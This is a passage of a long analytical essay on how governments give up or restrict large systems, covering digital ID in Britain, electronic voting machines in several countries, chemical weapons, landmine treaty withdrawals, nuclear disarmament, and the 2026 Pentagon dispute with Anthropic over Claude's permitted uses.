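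The NSA itself eventually preferred to end the phone records programme because it had produced so little, and targeted requests could replace it. This happened even though the programme covered almost the whole country, which should have made it much harder to give up. Section 702 was both widely used and had a strong claim to be useful, and it has continued despite proven misuse and even the loss of its statute. Three cases chosen for their contrasts cannot separate the effect of wide use from that of usefulness. They do suggest that a government can remove a large system if its own operators find it disappointing, and that scandal alone may not be enough if the operators are satisfied with it.

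### The return that was cancelled

The British government returned to the idea 15 years later, in September 2025, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a nationwide digital identity scheme meant to curb illegal working and make public services easier to use. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it. The scheme was projected to cost £1.8 billion over three years, but it was unclear whether the government had ever fully allocated the money (SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026)).

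The Cabinet Office's *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026) shows that officials were still recruiting business and civil society leaders to help build the system on 10 June 2026. Five weeks later, a spokesperson for the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Burnham would drop it and spend the time and money on priorities such as the cost of living. Burnham belonged to the same party as Starmer, so this time the reversal did not require a change of party in power. The national scheme had never entered service, so dropping it was not a rollback.

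Employers must still check that recruits have the right to work in the UK, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The state is also still pursuing some forms of digital identity. In September 2026, lawmakers were still debating the design of a government digital wallet, an app for storing official documents, and certified identity checks by private companies were close to becoming mandatory (Burt, 2026, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans*).

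## Electronic voting machines: countries that went back to paper

The Dutch national government withdrew the country's electronic voting machines in 2007, a year after campaigners showed how to tamper with them. Local officials had liked the machines, which counted votes quickly and needed fewer staff than paper ballots. Germany stopped using machines from the same company, Ireland scrapped a set it had hardly used, and most of the United States gave up similar equipment more slowly.

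Voters using these machines press a button or touch a screen, and software stores their choice in memory. When the polls close, the machine adds up the votes and shows the totals. Election staff can check that it recorded as many votes as there were voters, but those numbers would match even if the software had credited some votes to the wrong candidate, and a recount would produce the same totals. A miscount may therefore leave no trace, so a government that waited for proof of harm before acting might never get it. With paper ballots, voters can read their ballot before handing it in, and officials can count the ballots again later.

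### The Netherlands

By the local elections of March 2006, 97.7% of Dutch municipalities were using voting machines, according to *Voting with confidence* (2007), an official review by the Election Process Advisory Commission.

In October 2006 a group called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers published a security analysis of a voting machine made by Nedap, a Dutch company. The group had replaced the software on one machine and made it play chess, to prove that it was an ordinary computer that would run any program installed on it. The campaigners also questioned how securely municipalities stored and transported the machines, according to *The NGO Campaign on the Security of E-voting Machines in the Netherlands*, a case study by NDI, an American organisation that supports elections abroad. The secrecy of the vote was also at risk, because electronic devices give off faint radio signals that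 someone outside a polling station could potentially use to work out how a person had voted.

The minister responsible for elections suspended approval of one type of machine, but the general election that November went ahead with others. In December the minister set up two commissions, one to examine how the ministry had approved the machines and the other to review the whole election process.

The second commission agreed with the first that nobody could properly check the machines' work. No technical method could establish whether a machine had stored each vote correctly and only once, and the machines could not carry out a real recount. The commission preferred paper because anyone can understand the process, watch it and recount the ballots. It accepted that hand counts are slow and prone to error, and that 0.3 to 0.4% of paper votes were blank or invalid.

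On 27 September 2007, the day the commission reported, the government announced that it would withdraw the rules for approving voting machines. On 1 October a district court removed approval from all Nedap machines in a case the campaigners had brought that March, according to *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007), by the digital rights network EDRi. The other supplier's machines had already lost their approval, according to NDI's *Netherlands*.

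The commission wanted to keep some form of electronic voting. It recommended a machine that prints the voter's choice on a ballot and stores nothing, with a separate scanner to count the ballots. The equipment would have cost about €61 million, not including software or shielding against radio signals. In May 2008 the government rejected this plan too, and Dutch voters have marked their ballots by hand at polling stations ever since.

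The Dutch could remove their nearly universal voting machines within a year because they could still use paper. The law allowed paper ballots, and a few municipalities had never stopped using them. In March 2007 the commission's members watched a hand count in Amsterdam. After the switch, municipalities had to find more staff and wait longer for results, but ballot papers and boxes are cheap, and a volunteer can learn to count votes in an evening.

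### Ireland

Ireland tried Nedap machines in several constituencies in 2002, at a general election and a later referendum. The government then bought enough for the whole country. It planned to use them in the 2004 local and European elections but dropped the plan after an independent commission questioned their reliability, according to The Irish Times' *E-voting machines to be scrapped*.

The machines stayed in storage for years while officials decided their future. In May 2006 a member of the Irish parliament asked whether ministers had considered an "exit strategy" (Oireachtas, 2006). In July the independent commission recommended against using the machines until the government had changed both their hardware and software. The government ended the project only in April 2009, to avoid the cost of making the machines acceptable.

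The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Termination of Major ICT Projects* reports that Ireland spent €51.3 million on acquiring and developing the system, and €54.4 million in total by May 2009, including about €2.8 million for local storage. Election officials had arranged the storage before the machines arrived, and one lease, at €16,800 a year, was due to run until 2029. Nedap had agreed to take back the Dutch machines for disposal, but Ireland sold its own to a recycling company in 2012 for about €70,000, just over 0.1% of what the system had cost (EDRi's *Ireland*).

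Ireland is a marginal case of rollback, since its voting machines had counted real votes only in trials. Keeping them out of elections was easy because nearly everyone still voted on paper. The government took five more years to abandon the project, and storing the machines cost up to €706,000 a year in the meantime, The Irish Times reported. The auditor concluded that abandoning a project that does not work is right because it prevents further waste, but the same reasoning would have supported abandoning this one sooner.

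### The German test of public verifiability

Germany first used Nedap machines in the 1999 European elections. About two million voters in five states used them in the 2005 federal election, and two people challenged their use. The interior ministry had refused to release the machines' test reports, citing the manufacturer's trade secrets.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) found that using the machines had violated the constitution. The court reasoned that citizens in a democracy must be able to see for themselves that an election is honest, so when a state uses electronic machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

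Under this test, voters must be able to verify that the system has recorded their choice truthfully, at least as a basis for a later recount. An on-screen message confirming that the machine has registered a vote is not enough, and neither is a printed total. The government argued that official testing, seals and secure storage made the machines as safe as paper. The court replied that such measures cannot replace checks by citizens, and that even publishing the software's code would not be enough, because only specialists could assess it. It added that someone who tampers with paper ballots has to work hard and risks discovery, while a single change to software can affect every machine that runs it.

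The court also found that neither preventing accidental counting errors nor getting faster results justified an exception. Machines that give voters a record to check can prevent the same errors, and hand counts usually produced a preliminary result within hours.

The court let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated. It rejected the machines because citizens could not check them, which did not require proof of a miscount. A government could have applied the same test before buying them, since the lack of a paper record was obvious from the design.

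The ruling does not ban electronic voting, as the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* points out. The court struck down a regulation but upheld the law that permits voting machines, and it mentioned paper printouts and scanned ballots as possible solutions. Still, every federal election since 2005 has used paper.

### The United States

American governments bought electronic machines partly because of problems with paper ballots. In the 2000 presidential election, officials in Florida had to recount punch cards by hand, and many voters had not punched theirs all the way through. In 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which provided about $3 billion to modernise voting. The act phased out punch cards and lever machines and required each precinct to have at least one machine that disabled voters could use. Electronic machines were then the only ones that met this requirement,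 according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Direct Recording Electronic Voting Machine (DRE) Controversy*. Some printed a record for the voter to check, but many were paperless.

Several studies exposed security flaws in voting machines in 2003, while states were still buying them. Florida was among the first to change course, after a disputed race for Congress in 2006. Paperless machines in Sarasota County recorded no choice in that race from about 18,000 voters, and the Republican won by 369 votes. The losing Democrat went to court, but there were no paper ballots to show whether the machines had lost votes or people had skipped the race. Government tests later found no fault in the machines, and a confusing screen layout is the likelier explanation. The state legislature required paper ballots in 2007. Losing candidates always have a reason to look for faults in an election,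 while people wrongly accused by a welfare system may have no organisation or money behind them.

The table below shows the share of registered voters living in places that used the machines. The 2006 figure comes from Election Data Services, a consulting firm, and The Washington Times (2008) reported the firm's 2008 figure. The later figures come from Declare News' *What Is Meant by the Term ‘Paper Ballots’*, which uses data from Verified Voting, a nonprofit that tracks election equipment.

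| Election | Electronic machines of any kind | Paperless machines only |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 38% | – |
| 2008 | 32% | – |
| 2016 | 29% | 22% |
| 2020 | – | 9% |
| 2024 | – | 1.3% |

The decline nearly stalled between 2008 and 2016, then sped up. Russian cyberattacks on election systems in 2016 drew attention to the old warnings. Congress gave states $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million in 2020, which helped replace machines bought with earlier federal money.

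Returning to paper was also easier when machines were wearing out, because a county that had to buy new equipment anyway could switch without discarding machines that still worked. Electronic machines last 10 to 20 years, usually closer to 10, according to Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024*. Officials in Florida and California switched before their machines wore out. The New York Sun's *Record Number of U.S. Voters To Use Paper Ballots* reported that by 2008 thousands of touchscreens were sitting in warehouses there and elsewhere.

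Most places still count votes by computer. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) reports that 69% use hand-marked paper ballots, which scanners usually count, and 27% use devices that print a ballot from choices made on a screen. It describes the remaining 4% as paperless, but this figure probably includes machines that print a record, since it is three times the paperless share in 2024. Votes are no longer kept only in computer memory, so officials can check the count against paper. According to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for secure elections, 48 US states require some form of audit after an election. However, a printed ballot protects only voters who read it before handing it in.

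Louisiana is the last state to vote mainly without paper. Two small Texas counties also had paperless machines in 2025, but state law required them to switch by 2026, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Some of Louisiana's machines are about 35 years old, and two attempts to replace them have failed, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana moves closer to choosing new voting machines* (2026). In October 2026 the state invited suppliers to negotiate over a system that officials could audit, according to KEDM's *Procurement Solicitation issued for new voting system network* (2026). In December it was still evaluating the options, so the old machines remained in use.

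### Why Brazil kept its machines

Brazil introduced electronic voting in 1996 and extended it to all voters by 2000. Its machines keep no paper record of individual votes. Brazil tried printed records in 2002 but dropped them the next year. The Election Process Advisory Commission said that this and similar trials abroad had produced mixed results. India also votes electronically, but its machines now show each voter a printed slip.

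Defenders of the machines argue that paper worked badly in Brazil. Voters in legislative elections had to write down a candidate's name or number, which was difficult for people who could barely read, and hand counts gave local politicians opportunities for fraud. The machines show a photograph of the candidate and ask the voter to confirm. The economist Thomas Fujiwara compared towns just above and below the population cutoff for getting machines in 1998. In elections for state legislatures, the machines reduced blank and invalid votes by more than a tenth of turnout, mostly by helping less educated people cast valid votes. Dutch machines could not have made such a difference, because less than half a percent of Dutch paper votes were blank or invalid.

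Brazilian officials also rely on several safeguards. The machines do not connect to the internet, and political parties can inspect the software in advance. On election day, officials cast known votes on a random sample of machines to check whether the machines count them correctly. Each polling station prints its totals, so observers can compare them with the published results. No investigation has shown that fraud on the machines changed the outcome of an election.

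These safeguards would catch many errors, including any change to the totals after they left a polling station. But none lets ordinary voters confirm that a machine stored their choice correctly, so the system would almost certainly fail the German test. Brazil's clean record is also weaker evidence than it would be for paper, because a miscount may leave no trace. Brazil has in effect accepted less public verification in return for counting many more people's votes, a much better trade-off there than it was in the Netherlands.

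Brazil still does not print individual votes, despite pressure from politicians. President Jair Bolsonaro backed a constitutional amendment to require printing, which won 229 votes in the lower house in August 2021 but needed 308. After Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, his party asked the electoral court to annul votes from older machines. The court rejected the request and fined the party. Bolsonaro's unsupported claims of fraud probably made it harder for others to argue for printed votes on their merits. The German court had wanted elections to be open to checking partly so that officials could refute unjustified suspicion. Brazilian officials could answer Bolsonaro with test results and printed totals, but they had no individual paper votes to recount.

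## Weapons: chemical stockpiles destroyed, landmines given up and taken back

A government that gives up a weapon has to worry about enemies that keep theirs, a problem the Netherlands did not face when it went back to paper ballots. Governments negotiate arms treaties partly to ease that worry by having many states disarm together. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that declared a stockpile has destroyed it, and no member has left. Members of the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, destroyed more than 50 million mines, but five countries on NATO's eastern edge left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. At least three of them plan to make mines again.

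### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states go on making and storing them, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built up tens of thousands of tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to destroy any stockpile they hold and bans them from producing new weapons, as Chemistry World's *World’s declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job* explains. The treaty has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

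Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had almost 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria held the rest.

The original deadline for destroying chemical weapons was April 2007, with possible extensions to April 2012. Albania finished first, in July 2007, missing the original deadline even though its stockpile was only about 16 tonnes. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, at a Kentucky army depot on 7 July 2023. It missed the extended deadline by 11 years but met a later commitment to finish by 30 September 2023, according to Defense Department remarks carried by Israel National News.

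A US government editorial published by VOA describes destroying the US chemical stockpile as a technological challenge that took more than 30 years. Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of the stockpile in 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Army expected to finish by 1994 and spend about $1.7 billion, but the final cost was around $40 billion. Little of the delay came from military reluctance to give up the weapons. Some of the munitions leaked, and many held explosives as well as poison, so workers had to take them apart with remote-controlled machines. The Army planned to burn the contents, but people living near the depots in Kentucky and Colorado feared the fumes, and in the 1990s Congress made the Army look for other methods. By early 2012 the country had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile, and the last tenth took another 11 years.

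A government cannot sell unwanted nerve gas shells to a recycling company, as Ireland did with its voting machines. The United States had in effect decided to give up chemical weapons by 1991, when President George H. W. Bush promised that it would not use them even in retaliation once a treaty was in force. The three decades that followed therefore reflect the difficulty of disposing of the weapons much more than the difficulty of deciding to give them up.

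Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, verify that governments destroy their weapons. A state that joins has 30 days to declare what weapons it holds and where. Inspectors visit the storage sites, compare the contents with the declaration and fix seals so that nobody can move weapons unnoticed. The state also submits a plan for destroying the weapons. While a destruction plant is running, inspectors stay on site, count the munitions going in, watch through cameras, and check instrument readings and samples to confirm that the poison is gone. The treaty forbids a state to bury the weapons, dump them at sea or burn them in the open. After the Kentucky depot finished, OPCW (2023) confirmed that all the stockpiles members had declared were destroyed.

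### Undeclared stocks and later attacks

Inspectors can count only the weapons that governments show them or that they find themselves. Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone* noted that some states probably keep secret reserves. North Korea, which never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, may hold several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held the Syrian government responsible for further attacks, including with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, also kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in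 December 2024, it estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the programme, several times the number his government had declared.

In September 2017, Russia celebrated destroying the last of its chemical weapons stockpile. Less than six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. A similar agent poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. The United States has also accused Russian troops of using a choking agent in Ukraine, which Russia denies. In 2023, the OPCW said that the "use and threats of use of toxic chemicals as weapons" would remain one of its priorities.

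These attacks needed only a tiny fraction of what the two superpowers once stored. No member of the convention is known to have kept enough for the kind of chemical war both prepared for in the 1980s. The treaty removed that capability but did not end the use of chemicals to murder individuals or attack civilians.

### Why armies let them go

Gas is hard to use against a well-equipped enemy. Wind can disperse it or blow it back, troops in masks and protective suits survive most attacks, and the attackers then have to cross contaminated ground in the same hot suits. It works much better against people without protection. Iraq used gas heavily against Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it at Halabja in 1988, and Assad's victims were mostly civilians and rebels. The limited battlefield value of gas can therefore explain why Washington and Moscow were willing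 to disarm, but a dictator fighting an uprising may still find it useful.

The great powers also had substitutes. By the 1980s the United States had accurate conventional weapons and a nuclear arsenal to deter a chemical attack. Even so, it resumed production of chemical weapons, which President Richard Nixon had halted in 1969. In 1987 the Army began making a new shell that mixed two less dangerous chemicals in flight to form a nerve agent. Supporters argued that the country needed a modern stock to match the Soviet one. Production stopped in 1990, the year the American and Soviet governments agreed to end it and destroy most of their stocks. Substitutes made disarmament less risky, but American officials gave up chemical weapons only when the rivalry with the Soviet Union eased.

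Stigma explains less about chemical disarmament than people often assume. Revulsion at gas was already widespread in the 1920s and may have helped keep it off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, yet governments built their biggest stockpiles decades later. They could evidently condemn the weapon and still store it. Stigma did make gas riskier to use, since outrage over the Ghouta attack led Syria to surrender most of its stock.

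A comparison with biological weapons helps show the value of verification. The treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a founding member, secretly expanded its programme. Under the chemical treaty, American and Russian officials could rely on outside inspectors to confirm that the other side's stock was shrinking. Inspection has been much less useful against cheating. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another member country, but no government has done so, even over Syria or the Salisbury poisoning.

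### The Ottawa treaty

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it or pulls a wire, including a child gathering firewood 30 years after the war. In the mid-1990s, governments tried to restrict mines through United Nations talks that required every state to agree, and achieved little. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write a complete ban within 14 months. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Members may not use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal.

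By 2025, 94 members had destroyed their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign that pushed for the ban. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*, from the treaty's support office, gives a total of 53 million. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines.

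The Ottawa treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW's resident inspectors, and members mostly report on themselves. Many still destroyed their mines, which suggests that governments do not need intrusive verification to give up a weapon they no longer much want. Verification may matter more when each side fears the other's stockpile, as Washington and Moscow did. The treaty gave its eastern European members no assurance about Russia, the country that worried them most, because Russia never joined. China, India and the United States also stayed out.

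*2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearing charity MAG, reports 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and unexploded munitions in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020. About 84% of the victims were civilians. This total is a poor measure of whether the treaty works, because it includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, from home-made mines laid by armed groups, and in countries that never joined, such as Myanmar, which had the most.

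### Five withdrawals

The foreign ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa treaty in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five governments deposited their withdrawal notices between 27 June and 20 August (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice is deposited.

| Country | Joined | Left | Plans for new mines |
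|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | A possible option, but no production plan announced in 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | No production plan announced in 2025, but officials said it could start quickly |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | Production planned in cooperation with Finland |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | A million mines, with production from 2028 |
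| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | Talks with possible manufacturers |

*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian defence institute, gives the year each country joined the treaty. A MAG statement issued the day the Baltic states left confirms their withdrawal date, *Ban lifted* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) confirms Finland's, and the treaty's support office confirms Poland's.

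Lithuania's deputy defence minister told Reuters, as quoted by Eunews, that the country would spend "hundreds of millions of euros" on anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would begin building up production in early 2026 with Finnish cooperation. That timetable looks optimistic, since Finland does not expect its own production to be running until 2028. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026) reported in July that the Polish company Belma wants to make millions of mines, but that the military was still consulting the market.

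All five governments blamed Russia. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, cites the country's defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment". *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), from Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, finds that the biggest factor was a new view of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. It finds that politics in Finland and the United States, and Finland's economy and population, also played a part.

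JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) quotes the argument from opponents of withdrawal that the mines have "limited military utility but devastating humanitarian consequences". The war in Ukraine weakens the claim about military utility. Russian minefields did much to stall Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and anti-personnel mines made it dangerous for engineers to clear a path through the anti-tank mines around them. It is hard to say how much of the effect came from anti-personnel mines, which the treaty bans, because armies lay them together with anti-tank mines, which it allows. Finnish planners, who have a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres to defend, could reasonably decide not to assume that the anti-personnel mines contributed little.

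Five of the landmine treaty's 166 members withdrew, or 3%. Lebanon has since joined, bringing membership to 162. Many members never had mines to give up, so the 94 that destroyed a stockpile are a fairer comparison. At most five of those withdrew, or about 5%.

Neither percentage shows that the withdrawals were concentrated among Russia's neighbors. Eight members shared a land border with Russia in early 2025. Five have left, and a sixth, Ukraine, told the other members in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war. Of these eight, only Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally, still accept its obligations in full. Most other members have had no comparable reason to reconsider, so the fact that they have stayed is weak evidence that they would keep the ban if they were threatened.

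Ukraine's suspension has no legal basis in the treaty, as the other members affirmed at their meeting that December. A member can withdraw, but not while it is fighting a war. The rule is meant to hold states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it has not had that effect. Landmine Monitor reports growing signs that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2024 and 2025, and Ukrainian companies and individuals appear to be making them. Finland and its neighbours may have concluded that a government should leave the treaty before a war starts.

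### How Finland is rebuilding what it destroyed

Finland had destroyed over a million mines by August 2015, according to a country page of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. It replaced them with modernised anti-tank mines, directed fragmentation charges, drones, night vision equipment and rocket launchers (Euromaidan Press, *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing*, 2026). Finland therefore had the kind of fallback that made it easy for the Dutch to give up voting machines. The Finnish Defence Forces still value these weapons and intend to keep them, but now want mines as well. The replacements seemed good enough in 2012, but not after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

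According to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), a Finnish news agency report from October, the military wants to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million. It wants the same two types it gave up, a tripwire mine that fixes to a tree or post and a mine that explodes underfoot. The old mines were mostly 1960s designs that the Defence Forces had made themselves. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, says about half a dozen Finnish companies could make the new ones, including firms that machine metal parts for other industries.

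Countries that destroyed their landmines could still make more, because the designs are simple, the treaty lets members keep some mines for training (Finland still had more than 12,000 in 2025), and an ordinary engineering industry has the necessary tools. Officers could also learn from the war in Ukraine. Mikkonen said Ukrainians had shared what they knew about types of mine and their effect on the fighting, and that this was one reason Finland left the treaty.

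Destroying its landmines slowed Finland's return to them. In January 2026 the Defence Forces expected their first new mines during 2027, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. By October they were aiming to start domestic production in 2028 and were still asking companies whether they were interested. Finland will have spent more than a decade without a stockpile, including at least two years after it was legally free to rebuild one. The old mines could last over 50 years in storage, so if Finland had stored them in 2012 instead of destroying them, soldiers could probably have had them back within weeks. When an agency switches off software but keeps a copy, that is more like storing the mines than destroying them.

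The ban also raises the cost of returning to landmines for countries that have left it. Finland has to buy its mines at home partly because most of its partners are still bound by the ban and cannot sell it any, according to Demokraatti. This will become less of an obstacle as more countries leave and start producing mines. Mikkonen thought Poland and the Baltic states might want Finnish mines.

Finland says it will not lay live mines in peacetime, will train with harmless copies, and will record where it lays any mines in a war so that it can clear them afterwards. This policy is more careful than the one followed in Cambodia or Angola, where civilians walked into minefields they did not know were there. But Finland may not be able to keep good records in a war with Russia, because soldiers under fire lay mines in a hurry and either side may capture mined land.

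### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010. The convention bans bombs, rockets and shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, some of which fail to go off and then act like mines. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. No country had previously withdrawn from that treaty or from the mine ban.

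Lithuania had no stockpile of cluster munitions when it joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so the treaty worked like a pre-emptive ban. Leaving it allowed the army to acquire a weapon it had not previously had. Campaigners warned at the time that the decision would encourage other exits, and within a year four of Lithuania's neighbours and allies left the mine treaty with it. But the Russian threat is enough to explain those decisions, even if the cluster munitions vote had no effect on them.

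| Treaty | In force since | Members before the first exit or at present | Members that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | None |
| Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel mines | 1999 | 166 | 5 (3%) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2010 | 112 | 1 (0.9%) |

No country has left the chemical treaty, partly because members can cheat without leaving. Syria remained a member while its government gassed its own people. The five countries that left the mine treaty did so openly and gave notice, which is arguably better behaviour, though their withdrawals count against the treaty in a table like this one.

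### American mine policy since 1997

The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, so its limits on mines have depended on who was president.

| Year | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | Declined to sign the treaty, citing the defence of South Korea |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Dropped the aim of joining, but promised to stop using long-lasting mines after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | Ruled out use anywhere except the Korean peninsula |
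| 2020 | Trump | Allowed use elsewhere of mines that disarm themselves after a set time |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored the limit to Korea |
| 2024 | Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" |
| 2025 | Trump | Removed the geographical limit again |

Abramson describes the latest change, a memo of 2 December 2025 from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. It lets commanders decide where and when to use mines that disarm themselves, which the Ottawa treaty also bans.

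American forces' use of mines changed much less than the policy did. Abramson notes that from the 1990s the country made no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and exported none until the shipments to Ukraine. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. The military had largely stopped using the weapon, and this held through four policy changes between 2004 and 2022. But the country kept a stockpile, and no law prevented a return to the weapon. When Ukraine needed mines in 2024, President Joe Biden could supply them within months of Russia's advances, even though his own policy was among the strictest any president had adopted.

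### Nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered the programme closed, and technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. International inspectors then compared the production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

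By that time South Africa had lost most of its reasons for having nuclear weapons. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and the government wanted to end its isolation. It was also about to negotiate an end to white minority rule and may not have wanted to leave the weapons to its successors. The programme was small and secret, so no allies relied on it and few officers had built careers around it. Similarly, hardly anyone in Britain had an identity card when ministers scrapped them.

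Larger nuclear powers have cut their arsenals without giving them up. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and an estimated 12,200 at the start of 2025, a fall of more than 80%. Around 9,600 of those were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. Russia and the United States owned nearly nine in ten. These cuts count as restrictions because the remaining arsenals could still destroy any country and their owners have spent heavily on modernising them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and China has been adding to its stock.

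A nuclear arsenal is much harder to rebuild than a stock of landmines, mainly because the material takes years to make. South Africa melted down its six bombs but kept the highly enriched uranium, enough for several new ones, and its engineers still knew how to build them. It has shown no interest in rebuilding its arsenal. It has no nuclear-armed neighbour, whereas Finland bordered Russia when it gave up its mines.

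## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 President Trump ordered the US Defense Department to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The department did so in a little over seven months, even though the military was using Claude in a war with Iran that began the day after the order. Software doesn't pose the kind of disposal problem that chemical weapons did, which took decades to destroy. The department replaced Claude with other companies' models rather than giving up military AI, and its use of AI seems to have grown in the meantime.

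### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, software that answers questions and follows instructions written in ordinary language. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to add the words "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. These details come from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

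The Defense Department mainly objected to a company deciding how the armed forces could use a lawful tool. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a statement in which the department said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". The department had also said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions, Ma (2026) reports in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*.

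Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, "not operational decision-making". Critics of the department's position also doubted that the law limited surveillance enough. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains that existing surveillance law does not account for AI. The Pentagon can already collect extensive information about people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits, and AI could make it far easier to use that information against civilians. A promise to stay within the law might therefore allow much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

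Ma suggests that the dispute may have depended on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". If the department planned neither use, it could have accepted both exceptions without giving up much, unless it expected to argue with Anthropic later about borderline cases. Anthropic could have relied on the department's stated intentions, unless it feared that officials would change their minds.

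Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The department threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract or label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth had also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to obtain an unrestricted version of Claude. Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February. It said the latest compromise contained "legalese" that would let the department ignore the safeguards "at will" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

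### The order and the supply-chain designation

About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Defense Department and other agencies that used it more deeply had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

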